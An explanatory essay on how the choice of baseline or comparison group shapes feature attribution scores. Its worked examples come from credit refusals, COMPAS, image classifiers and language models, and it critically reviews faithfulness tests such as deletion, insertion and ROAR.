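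|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A reader of the first row would think that credit score, income and debt had nothing to do with the rejection. In the second row, they account for 0.07 of a gap of 0.23. Sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, since the confidence intervals are narrower than ±0.001. But the leading feature is the same in both rows, so the choice of group matters here only to someone who looks beyond that feature.

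The low acceptance rate explains the zeros, because the first row mostly compares this borrower with people the model also rejected. Each score against all applicants is a weighted average of the score against accepted applicants (15%) and the score against rejected ones (85%). For income, accepted applicants contribute only 15% of 0.02, or 0.003, so the score against other rejected applicants must also be close to zero.

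Pliatsika built a case where the right answer is known. In an invented data set of 28,000 people who want to audition for a survival show, muscle mass, height and gender determine the result, in arbitrary units:

- Muscle mass up to 50: "no".
- Muscle mass from 50 to 100: "maybe" for every man, but only for women with a height above 50. Other women get "no".
- Muscle mass above 100: "yes".

A woman with a muscle mass of 91 and a height of 47 gets a "no", and her agent asks why she didn't at least get a "maybe". Pliatsika trained a neural network on the data and explained its output with marginal fill-in. When the comparison group was everyone, muscle mass had the largest score, and gender also scored high. Pliatsika then limited the comparison group to people who got "maybe" and changed the output being explained to 1 for "maybe" and 0 for anything else. Muscle mass stopped contributing,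 and gender became the main reason.

The comparison group and the output being explained are separate choices. The group supplies the values that replace absent features, and the output determines what counts as success. Because we know the rules, we can calculate exact scores for each combination of group and output and see which change mattered. When the output is the result itself, the table codes "no", "maybe" and "yes" as 0, 1 and 2.

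| Compared with | Output explained | Muscle mass | Gender | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Result, 0 to 2 | −0.36 | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| Everyone | "Maybe" or not | +0.22 | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| "Maybe" group | Result, 0 to 2 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| "Maybe" group | "Maybe" or not | 0 | −0.57 | −0.43 |

The change comes entirely from the new group. Everyone in it has a muscle mass between 50 and 100, as the contestant does, so muscle mass can't explain why their result differed from hers. Changing only the output turns the score for muscle mass positive, because hers is high enough for a "maybe" but too low for a "yes". The last two rows also match the rules, under which she would have got a "maybe" if she had been a man or taller. Pliatsika notes that the larger role of gender could affect whether someone considers the decision discriminatory.

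The same paper uses real census data from California in an example where a logistic regression predicts whether people earn more than \$50,000. The prediction to explain is for a 28-year-old woman who earns less than \$50,000, works full time for the federal government and has an associate's degree. She wants to know how a higher degree would affect her salary. Schooling scored much higher when the references were full-time federal employees with at least an associate's degree than when they were the whole population.

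The second group is closer to her question, but Pliatsika selected it partly by schooling, so nobody in it has less education than she does, and we would expect schooling to play a larger role. The scores also divide up the existing gap between her and the group, which is different from the effect of a degree. To find out what the model would predict for her with a bachelor's degree, she could change that one entry and run the model again. The model can't show how a degree would change her actual pay, because that depends on the labour market.

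For images, the foil can be another class. In the handwritten-digit example from the previous section, the references for a 7 can be 1s and 7s, to find what sets this image apart from other 1s and 7s, or 5s and 8s, to find what makes it look like a 1 or a 7 instead of a 5 or an 8.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have official guidance on the choice of comparison group. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to get them. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways for a lender with a credit scoring system to choose those reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders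 may also use any method that produces results substantially similar to either.

The comment on selecting reasons still describes both methods after the 2026 change to the regulation, which concerned other matters. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on April 22 removed the "effects test", which concerned practices with unequal results for different groups, and changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress from its audit office, gives July 21 as the date the rule took effect.

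On a scorecard that adds up points, the difference between an applicant's points for a factor and the average points for that factor equals the linear attribution, $w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$. The applicant with income 50 and debt 20 scores 40, below the pass mark of 60. Suppose applicants who barely passed have an average income of 54 and average debt of 16.

| Compared with | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
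| All applicants (40, 10) | +20 | −30 |
| Applicants who barely passed (54, 16) | −8 | −12 |

Debt is the only reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but income is also a reason when the comparison is with those who barely passed. The lender may use either method, and the applicant may not be able to tell which. Under the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. None of the comments on reasons requires the lender to name the comparison group, so someone who reads "income" on a notice doesn't learn which group's income theirs fell below.

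*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that the law doesn't define "principal reason" well, and that neither method uses the decision boundary as its point of comparison. Applicants who barely passed are close to the boundary in total score, but they can differ a lot from the refused applicant on any one factor. Comparing this applicant with the nearest point on the boundary, as in the earlier section on neutral baselines, gave −6.2 for income and −13.8 for debt, though the total is −20 either way.

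Most machine learning models don't award points factor by factor, so a lender needs an attribution method to produce something equivalent. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses Shapley values with a single baseline. In its demonstration, the lender declines anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.25. The baseline is a point in the acceptance region made from the 75th percentile of each predictor. For one declined applicant, the method attributed the decision mainly to the age of their credit history and, much less, to the number of recent credit inquiries. This baseline is neither the average applicant nor an average of those who barely passed, so a lender that wanted to rely on the commentary would need to check that one of the two methods it describes gives similar reasons.

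A lender that compares an applicant only with people who barely passed can still choose which of those people to include. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* simulates an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who uses 53% of their revolving credit. Delinquency contributes the most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of those who barely passed, but revolving credit use contributes the most when the comparison group has more similar delinquency histories and uses 27% of its revolving credit on average.

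Both answers are accurate, but I expect most readers of a notice want the first, because a serious delinquency matters just as much even if some people passed despite a similar one.

 *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* warns that ambiguity of this kind can let providers select explanations that are difficult to contest.

### Should everyone get the same reference?

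One remedy is to use the same reference for everyone, usually the whole population. Pliatsika presents the argument that a standard reference makes explanations easier to compare and leaves readers with fewer technical choices to understand, but then rejects this approach.

Attribution scores are harder to compare when the reference varies from case to case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) gives each anomaly a reference sample of similar records, partly to avoid the arbitrariness of a fixed baseline. The scores for two anomalies are then measured against different references. If the reference records are similar enough to the anomaly, they may also share whatever made it unusual.

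The linear model shows how much standardisation comparability requires. Let applicants $a$ and $b$ have references $r$ and $s$. The difference between their scores for feature $i$ is

$$w_i(a_i - r_i) - w_i(b_i - s_i) = w_i(a_i - b_i) - w_i(r_i - s_i).$$

The last term is the difference between the two references, and it disappears when $r = s$. Scores are equally comparable under any shared reference, so a lender can compare every refused applicant with the same group of people who barely passed instead of with the population average. In models with interactions, the choice of shared reference can affect the difference between two applicants' scores, but both scores still have the same starting point.

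Pliatsika's reply is that standardisation puts consistency ahead of validity. A fixed reference also fixes the question, which may not be the one the reader has. This is convincing for the refused applicant or the contestant's agent. It is less convincing for a regulator who compares thousands of decisions, and Pliatsika accepts that an audit may need the whole population as its reference, while advice to one person may need similar neighbours. (Pliatsika also proposes a card that tells readers which reference they are looking at.)

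Tailored references can also give unstable scores. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested variants that use an optimiser to generate references with a different outcome. One variant did best on contrast and on concentrating the scores on few features, but its scores were unstable when the input changed slightly. Another variant's scores were unstable and spread over many features.

### Disparities that the group shares

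With marginal fill-in, a feature scores zero if it has the same value in every reference as in the input, as black pixels do against a black baseline. Sometimes people choose the references for this reason. Pliatsika mentions a 75-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years, for which men of the same age are a better reference than the general population, which is clinically irrelevant. His doctor already knows he is old and wants to know what else affects his risk.

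The same property can hide discrimination. Suppose the organisers of the survival show compare the rejected contestant only with women who got "maybe". Height scores −1 and gender scores 0. She is shorter than those women, but these scores don't show that men face no height requirement. If the references are instead men with her muscle mass and height, gender scores −1 and the other features score 0. An auditor who suspects a particular feature should include a comparison group that matches the person on every other feature.

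A standard reference doesn't prevent the problem. In the hiring example, being male scored only 0.10 under the men-only policy because 90% of applicants were men. If 99% had been men, the score would have been 0.01.

The choice of comparison group can also reveal a disparity. In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2021) studied COMPAS, a system whose risk scores help judges in nine US states decide on bail. Its makers have not published their code, so Watson trained a random forest to imitate its scores for violent reoffending, using records from Broward County, Florida. Of the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94% were African American, compared with 60% of the whole data set.

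Watson compared these defendants with 356 others who were at most 33 years old and had at least one prior offence, but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. The gap between Black and white defendants in the score for race was significantly larger with this group as the reference than with everyone. The equation above shows that in a linear model the gap would be the same for any shared reference. The increase suggests that race had a larger effect when combined with some values of the other features, and that averaging over everyone partly hid this. This is evidence about Watson's imitation of COMPAS, and only indirectly about COMPAS itself.

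### Would a causal model settle it?

Some researchers think explanations conflict because we lack causal knowledge. They argue that there would be one correct set of scores if we knew how each feature influences the others. Pliatsika agrees that this knowledge would help fill in absent features but replies that someone would still have to choose the reference population and the output to explain.

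The bike-rental example with causal fill-in supports this reply. On a 13 °C winter day, season scored −40 and temperature scored +60 relative to the average day of the year. If we keep the causal model but compare the same day with other winter days, which average 3 °C, season scores 0 and temperature scores +100. A manager planning for the whole year would want the first pair of scores, while a manager wondering why this week is busier than the rest of the winter would want the second.

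### Fitting the group to the person

Watson goes furthest in tailoring the reference to the person who asks. He argues that no single explanation is ideal for everyone, but that some are better than others. The person specifies which outcome to use as the contrast, any features to hold fixed, and how the other features may vary. Watson calls the cases that fit this description the relevant subspace and uses them as the reference distribution.

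One of his examples is Ruth, a loan applicant from the German Credit data. A model gives her a 0.73 probability of success, just under the threshold of 0.74. The average is 0.70, so scores against everyone would explain why she did slightly better than average, when she wants to know why she failed. Watson compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. On the log-odds scale, the scores are:

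| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Job | +0.128 |
| Loan amount | +0.061 |
| Savings | +0.013 |
| Gender and marital status | 0 each |
| Loan duration | −0.115 |
| Age | −0.168 |

Watson points to the duration, which is about double the group's average and which Ruth can change. She needs only 0.05 more on this scale to reach the threshold. But her age has a larger negative score, even though the group was supposed to share her demographics, so the comparison did not fully remove the effect of factors she can't change.

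The score for duration also doesn't guarantee that a shorter loan would help. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the gap between scores and advice with $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ gets a score of +2. That person might try to raise $x$ further, but this would lower the output, which is already at its maximum. When there are several features, a more desirable reference doesn't remove the problem, because a Shapley value averages the effects of many hypothetical changes, and changing one feature alone is only one of them. Before Ruth reapplies, someone should run the model with the shorter duration.

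Watson also lets preferences affect the choice of comparison group. In one example, two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical data and a high predicted risk of diabetes progression. Bert would rather eat less fat, and Ernie fewer carbohydrates. Each is compared with a different group, and body mass index scores 95 and blood pressure 29 for Bert, but 43 and 67 for Ernie. According to Watson, a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight and a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure, so each man's explanation supports the diet he prefers.

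To choose between groups, Watson asks which scores lead to the highest expected utility for the person. This criterion has a serious flaw, which his own COMPAS example brings out. A young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue. Suing is worth 5 if the system is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. If the defendant believes that the system is biased with probability $p$, the expected utility of suing is

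$$5p - (1 - p) = 6p - 1.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 2, and at $p = 0.7$ it is 3.2. The criterion therefore selects whichever group makes bias look more likely, whether or not the system is biased. In Watson's example, the defendant should sue under either explanation, so the selected one doesn't improve the decision. Watson proves that only his values satisfy Shapley's conditions together with this criterion, but he does so by assuming that any group with a higher expected utility misrepresents the person's question.

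Watson anticipates the charge of confirmation bias and gives three replies. First, there may be no cases that fit the description, which is itself informative. Second, if there are only a few, the estimates will be unstable, and a proper statistical test should reveal that. Third, people who disagree about the group will have to state their choices openly. The first two replies don't help when many large groups are available. A lender with thousands of past applicants could try a dozen large groups and keep the one that gives the reasons hardest to dispute.

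Disclosing the comparison group helps only if the lender also discloses the groups it tried and dropped. Following Merrick and Taly's order of steps is a simple safeguard, provided that someone writes down the question and the comparison group before anyone sees the scores.

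## Can faithfulness tests show which baseline is right?

Researchers have built many tests of whether an attribution is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually does. The most popular ones remove the features with the highest scores and track the model's output. Haug and colleagues compared baselines for tabular data in this way. A user who can't decide between two baselines might hope to do the same for any model and keep the one that does better on the test.

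### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test on a photograph has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution and rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixel with something uninformative, run the model again and record its output for the class.
3. Replace the next pixel as well, and continue until none of the photograph is left.
4. Add up the recorded outputs.

If $u_{1:k}$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features, the result is

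$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x \text{ with } u_{1:k} \text{ replaced}).$$

A low total is good because it means the output fell early. An insertion test starts from the fully replaced image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high total is good.

Both tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't distinguish between baselines that produce the same order. In the loan example, income scored higher than debt against all three references, so every deletion test gives the same result for all three attributions, even though the attributions differ on whether income helped the applicant.

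Step 2 also needs a replacement value, so the test has to choose its own stand-in for an absent feature.

### The replacement value decides the ranking

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with a value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the attribution of feature $i$ when $r$ is the baseline. The output therefore falls fastest when we replace features in order from largest to smallest attribution, so no baseline gives a better score than the one that matches the test's replacement values.

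Take $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (10, 2), where the output is 16. The table gives the two recorded outputs and their total for each order of removal.

| What the test does to a feature | $x_1$ first | $x_2$ first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 10 + 0 = 10 | $x_1$ first |
| Sets it to its value in (9, 0) | 15 + 9 = 24 | 10 + 9 = 19 | $x_2$ first |
| Subtracts noise that averages 0.5 | 15.5 + 14 = 29.5 | 14.5 + 14 = 28.5 | $x_2$ first |
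| Adds noise that averages 0.5 | 16.5 + 18 = 34.5 | 17.5 + 18 = 35.5 | $x_1$ first |

With a zero baseline, the attributions are 10 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first. With (9, 0) as the baseline, they are 1 and 6, so $x_2$ ranks first. Each ranking scores better than the other on the faithfulness test that uses its own baseline's values.

The first row is an example of the linear-model result from Picard and colleagues mentioned earlier, that any method that ranks the features by $w_i x_i$ is optimal with zero replacement. These methods include gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which scores a pixel by the average output over randomly masked copies in which that pixel is visible.

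Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for uniform noise. The input's own values do drop out in that case, leaving only the slopes, but the last two rows of the table show that the conclusion holds only if the noise lowers the features. Their noise is between 0 and 1, so adding it raises the output wherever the slope is positive, and the plain gradient's order gives the worst total instead of the best. This error in the proof doesn't affect their broader point that which method scores best depends on how the test alters the features.

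### Eleven ways to blank out a photograph

Neural networks are harder to analyse, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect using a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their replacements included black, random colours, two kinds of noise, the average colour of the data set or of the image itself, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequencies.

Researchers used deletion to score over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs. When they changed what replaced the deleted pixels, the ranking of the methods changed too. They warn that someone could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

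The ranking was more stable under insertion, staying much the same across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues then measured how far the altered image at each step was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were not.

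Their explanation is that insertion begins with a fully replaced image, which is unlike anything in the network's training data. A method then does well if the first pixels it restores quickly make the image resemble the training data again, whatever the replacement was. If that is right, the stable ranking mostly reflects how the network responds to images unlike those it was trained on. On a vision transformer, another type of image model, the insertion ranking did vary somewhat, and the deletion ranking was as unstable as before.

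The ranking of methods still depended on the replacement when Picard and colleagues tested a combined score, insertion minus deletion, with 12 methods and 10 replacements. Blücher and colleagues had proposed this score as a remedy and found it fairly stable.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without making the image unusual for the network. None of the replacements they tested met both conditions, and those that removed more information generally made the image more unusual. Many also failed to act as a blank input, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of the replacement.

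Filling the gap with a generative model has a different drawback. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution correctly ranks the snow highest. A deletion test removes the snow first, but the generative model paints in new snow, so the output barely changes and the correct attribution scores badly.

Picard and colleagues propose instead to search for an image that brings the network's last hidden layer to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the other replacements, but the resulting image varies a lot between networks. It is also one more proposal for a neutral baseline, so a test that uses it will tend to favour attributions computed against it, for the same reason that a test with black pixels favours a black baseline.

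### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with strange images is to train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

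An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why retraining matters. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels. A network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information.

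They also built an artificial data set with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

On three large sets of photographs, the basic methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both compute gradients on noisy copies of the photograph, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients and VarGrad takes their variance. In these experiments, integrated gradients used a black baseline, while the test replaced pixels with the average colour, so the two made different comparisons.

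Besides taking computing time, retraining changes the model, so the test no longer examines the one that the attribution explains. Suppose the original model uses only one of two identical features, so marginal fill-in gives that feature all the credit. When the test removes it, the new model learns to use the other, accuracy stays the same, and the attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem with redundant features. They suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the copies are gone.

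*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a further weakness of ROAR. Blurring a finished saliency map can't add information about the model, because it uses neither the model nor the photograph. Yet blurring the maps before the test improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. A second filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood, improved the result in 74 of 81. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to remove some of its biases. Some individual improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive.

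The likely reason is that the test favors rankings that remove pixels in solid patches. Song and colleagues compared two random rankings, which contain no information about a model, on photographs of birds. Removing half of the pixels at random left the retrained network 71% accurate, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate.

ROAR measures how much information about the correct label remains in the data after features are removed, which helps with the problem of unfamiliar images. But a lender's choice of baseline, whether all applicants or those who barely passed, can affect the result only by changing how the features are ranked.

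### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. The result holds only under specific conditions, so it does not by itself make faithfulness tests unnecessary.

The theorem is about a user who sees the attribution for one input and wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ changes by at most $\delta$ and the other features stay fixed. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and applies some rule to the scores to choose between them. Call the rule's success rate on models with the first behaviour its specificity, and its success rate on models with the second its sensitivity. Then for any rule,

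$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip that ignores the scores achieves 0.5 on both, so it does as well as the best possible rule. Three conditions apply:

- The method is complete, and it is linear in the sense that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal fill-in qualify. Conditional fill-in doesn't when features are correlated, as the credit for lifting ability in the men-only hiring model shows.
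- Feature $j$ is continuous, and at least some of the reference distribution lies further than $\delta$ from its actual value.
- The possible models include ones that have either behaviour near the input and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Both success rates are worst cases over all possible models. The theorem therefore shows that every rule fails on some models, but a rule could still work on a typical one.

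A one-feature example shows how the proof works. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) = \min(3x,\ 2 - x).$$

Both functions return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But near the input, the first function rises and the second falls. Another baseline might give these two functions different scores, but a flexible class of models will contain another pair that get the same score with that baseline. Choosing a better baseline therefore doesn't avoid the theorem, unless the whole reference distribution lies within $\delta$ of the input.

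The scores can still be right about their own comparison under the theorem. In both models, the score of 1 correctly accounts for the difference in output between 0 and 1. The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, where most methods recover the behaviour exactly, or the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is always right about small enough changes.

They give evidence that the problem isn't confined to rare worst cases. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they prove that under mild conditions the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets, and used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and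 integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

Integrated gradients generally did worse when its baseline was the average input than when it was every feature's minimum value, though results with both were often close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know in advance which baseline is better without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

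For questions like these, it is simpler to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues obtained the correct answers for their experiments this way, using 20 altered copies per feature. The number of runs needed rises steeply if several features may change together. They estimate that reliably checking whether small changes to ten pixels of a watermark affect a model would take roughly 20,000 runs, even if the model's output can't change abruptly.

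### Do good test results help readers?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues audited eight Shapley variants and found no reliable gain in the accuracy of people's decisions. They also ran deletion and insertion tests on the same variants. The audit covered five data sets on health, credit, income and fraud, with two types of model for each. Participants saw cases in random order, some without an explanation. Each explanation showed the four features with the largest scores.

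The variants that did best on the tests were not the ones people found clear. The deletion score here measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, and a lower score is better.

| Variant | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Odds of a "clear" rating, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| References chosen by the model's output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
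| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Product of marginals | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score of the eight variants and the worst clarity rating. Its lead in deletion is uncertain because the scores varied widely between data sets. If the test also removed features by setting them to zero, that match with the baseline would help explain the lead. References chosen by the model's output had the best insertion score, but participants found those explanations confusing too.

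Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then checked whether test results for individual cases predicted how clear people found the explanation or how confident they felt. None of the standard measures was positively associated with either. The researchers recommend using such measures for debugging, not as a substitute for studies with people.

To keep the comparison fair, they trained a neural network for each variant to produce its scores quickly. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more careful calculation in 90% of cases for the zero baseline but only 63% for conditional fill-in. Some of the differences between variants may therefore come from the networks' unequal accuracy. Even a perfect study of this kind would show only which explanations people like or use well, not which comparison answers their question.

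### Similar test results for unrelated maps

Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, ran a faithfulness test in which the values that replaced removed inputs always matched the baseline. They explained the predictions of neural operators, networks that take a whole field as input and predict another field. An input field might be how easily fluid passes through the ground at each point. Their method trains a second network to produce the Shapley values in one pass.

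To measure faithfulness, they took 10,000 random groups of regions, kept the actual values in each group and set all the other regions to the baseline. They then checked how well the sum of each group's scores predicted the change in output, using a weighted $R^2$ that is 1 if the predictions are perfect. The table gives median results for fields divided into 1,024 regions, with each region's baseline set either to zero or to the average of that field.

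| Problem | Method | Zero baseline | Average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through porous ground | Integrated gradients | 0.951 | 0.987 |
| Flow through porous ground | OperatorSHAP | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Diffusion with sorption | Integrated gradients | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Diffusion with sorption | OperatorSHAP | 0.994 | 0.915 |

Stiller and colleagues conclude that the baseline had no meaningful effect on measured faithfulness, yet the two baselines gave unrelated attributions. They calculated reference maps for both baselines with 300,000 model runs per map, and the median correlation between the two was −0.24 for the porous ground and −0.02 for the other problem.

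The two maps of the porous ground differ because a value of zero makes a region impermeable. With a zero baseline, the credit therefore goes mainly to the regions next to the point of interest, which control whether any fluid reaches it. With the average as the baseline, fluid can pass everywhere, and regions across the whole field contribute. An engineer would want the zero-baseline map to study blockages and the average-baseline map to study ordinary variation in the ground. Both maps score highly on the test because it checks each one against its own baseline.

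The same test is good at detecting when the software has computed a comparison badly. Stiller and colleagues also gave KernelSHAP about 2,000 model runs for the 1,024 regions of porous ground. With the zero baseline, its $R^2$ was −6.4, far worse than predicting the same change for every group, and its map had a correlation of 0.08 with the reference map for that baseline. Integrated gradients scored 0.951 with the same baseline, so the baseline didn't cause KernelSHAP's poor result.

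An accurate computation can also give a low $R^2$. On a reaction–diffusion problem with 64 regions, OperatorSHAP's $R^2$ was only 0.25, but its maps had a correlation of 0.98 with the reference maps. The regions in this problem interact so strongly that adding up even accurate Shapley values can't predict the output well. Comparing the maps with those from a slower, more accurate calculation that uses the same baseline can show whether a low $R^2$ comes from a bad computation or from such interactions.

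Similarly, suppose a lender has decided to compare a refused applicant with those who barely passed. It could draw the replacement values in a deletion test from that group and use the results to choose between programs or sample sizes. If it draws the replacement values from all applicants instead, a different ranking may do better on the test, but that is no reason to change the comparison group.

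## What stands in for a missing word or activation in a language model?

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then uses the embeddings to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. This process has no obvious way to represent a missing word.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the expected answer is "Mary". To find out how much the second "John" contributed, we have to put something in its place, or nothing:

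| Treatment of the second "John" | Grammar | Position of later words | Familiar to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | "gave" loses its subject | Each moves forward by one | Real tokens in an odd sentence |
| Padding token | Gap in the sentence | Unchanged | Rarely, in the middle of a sentence |
| Mask token | Gap in the sentence | Unchanged | Only if the model trained with masks |
| All-zero embedding | Gap in the sentence | Unchanged | No, it matches no token |
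| Another name, such as "Mary" | Intact | Unchanged if the names have equally many tokens | Yes |

The substitute name disrupts the input least, but it adds information. When Mary gives the drink, the expected answer becomes "John", so the score compares John with Mary rather than with no one.

### A token for "nothing here"

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. Training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the researchers treated zero as the limiting case of an unimportant word, though they acknowledged that it isn't a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in the scores from integrated gradients and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause.

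*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against using padding tokens, which software adds to make texts equally long, as a baseline. Their embedding is untrained and could be close to a real word's by chance. The paper argues for the mask token instead, which some models learn to replace with the right word during training. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested both tokens against the rule that a model's output for a baseline should be near zero. At a maximum length of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding. At a length of one token, both gave about 1.4, so neither meets the rule for very short texts.

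These arguments assume a model that learned by filling in masks, but most chatbots learn by predicting the next token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses mask tokens with large language models, arguing that they introduce no out-of-distribution artefacts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the output for a missing token is meaningful only if the model trained on inputs with missing tokens. I find this more convincing, because a mask token that a model never trained on is no better than padding.

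Madsen and colleagues therefore built Steerling-8B, a model trained to restore randomly masked tokens. A token's score is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces that token. This is occlusion with a replacement the model saw during training.

Even a trained mask doesn't mean "nothing", because the model can predict the hidden word from the rest of the text. Its output is therefore close to an average over the likely words, much as in conditional fill-in. If we hide "York" in "the New York Stock Exchange", the output may barely change, even if the model normally uses that word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this averaging explicitly, by letting the position take any value in the vocabulary and computing the probability of the response given the other tokens.

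Another option is to leave the token in place and prevent the model from reading it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this in its faithfulness test by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one position reads from another. This needs no stand-in, but attention weights add up to one, so the remaining tokens get more attention than before.

### No words between the words

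Integrated gradients needs a path of inputs as well as a baseline. For a photograph and a black baseline, the halfway point is a dimmer photograph. For text, the path runs between embeddings, which in GPT-2 small are lists of 768 numbers. The vocabulary is a finite set of points in that space, and a straight line between two of them almost never passes through a third.

Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers, and "John" is (4, 0), "Mary" is (0, 4) and "store" is (−3, −1). The point halfway from "Mary" to "John" is (2, 2), which doesn't correspond to any word. Integrated gradients uses the slope there even though no text could produce that input. The scores still add up correctly, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem.

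*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes two alternatives. Discretized integrated gradients bends the path to keep it close to real words, but searching for those words is slow. Sequential integrated gradients gives each word its own baseline, in which only that word is replaced by a mask.

In the sequential version, only one word's embedding changes along the path, so by completeness that word's scores add up to the output for the full text minus the output with the word masked. Before any rescaling, this difference is the occlusion score, which needs only one extra run of the model and no path.

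### Which output, and which pieces of text?

A classifier returns a single prediction, whereas a chatbot makes a new prediction for each token of its answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each generated token as a separate classification whose input is the prompt plus everything generated so far. The first four tokens of an answer can therefore contribute much of the fifth token's score.

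*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces question tokens with padding in its tests but keeps the generated tokens fixed, because they are the reasoning being explained. If that reasoning already contains "so the total is 12", removing the question will hardly affect a final answer of 12, so the question gets little credit even though it produced the reasoning. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) instead compares the finished answer with a run that has padding in its place, as if the model had written nothing.

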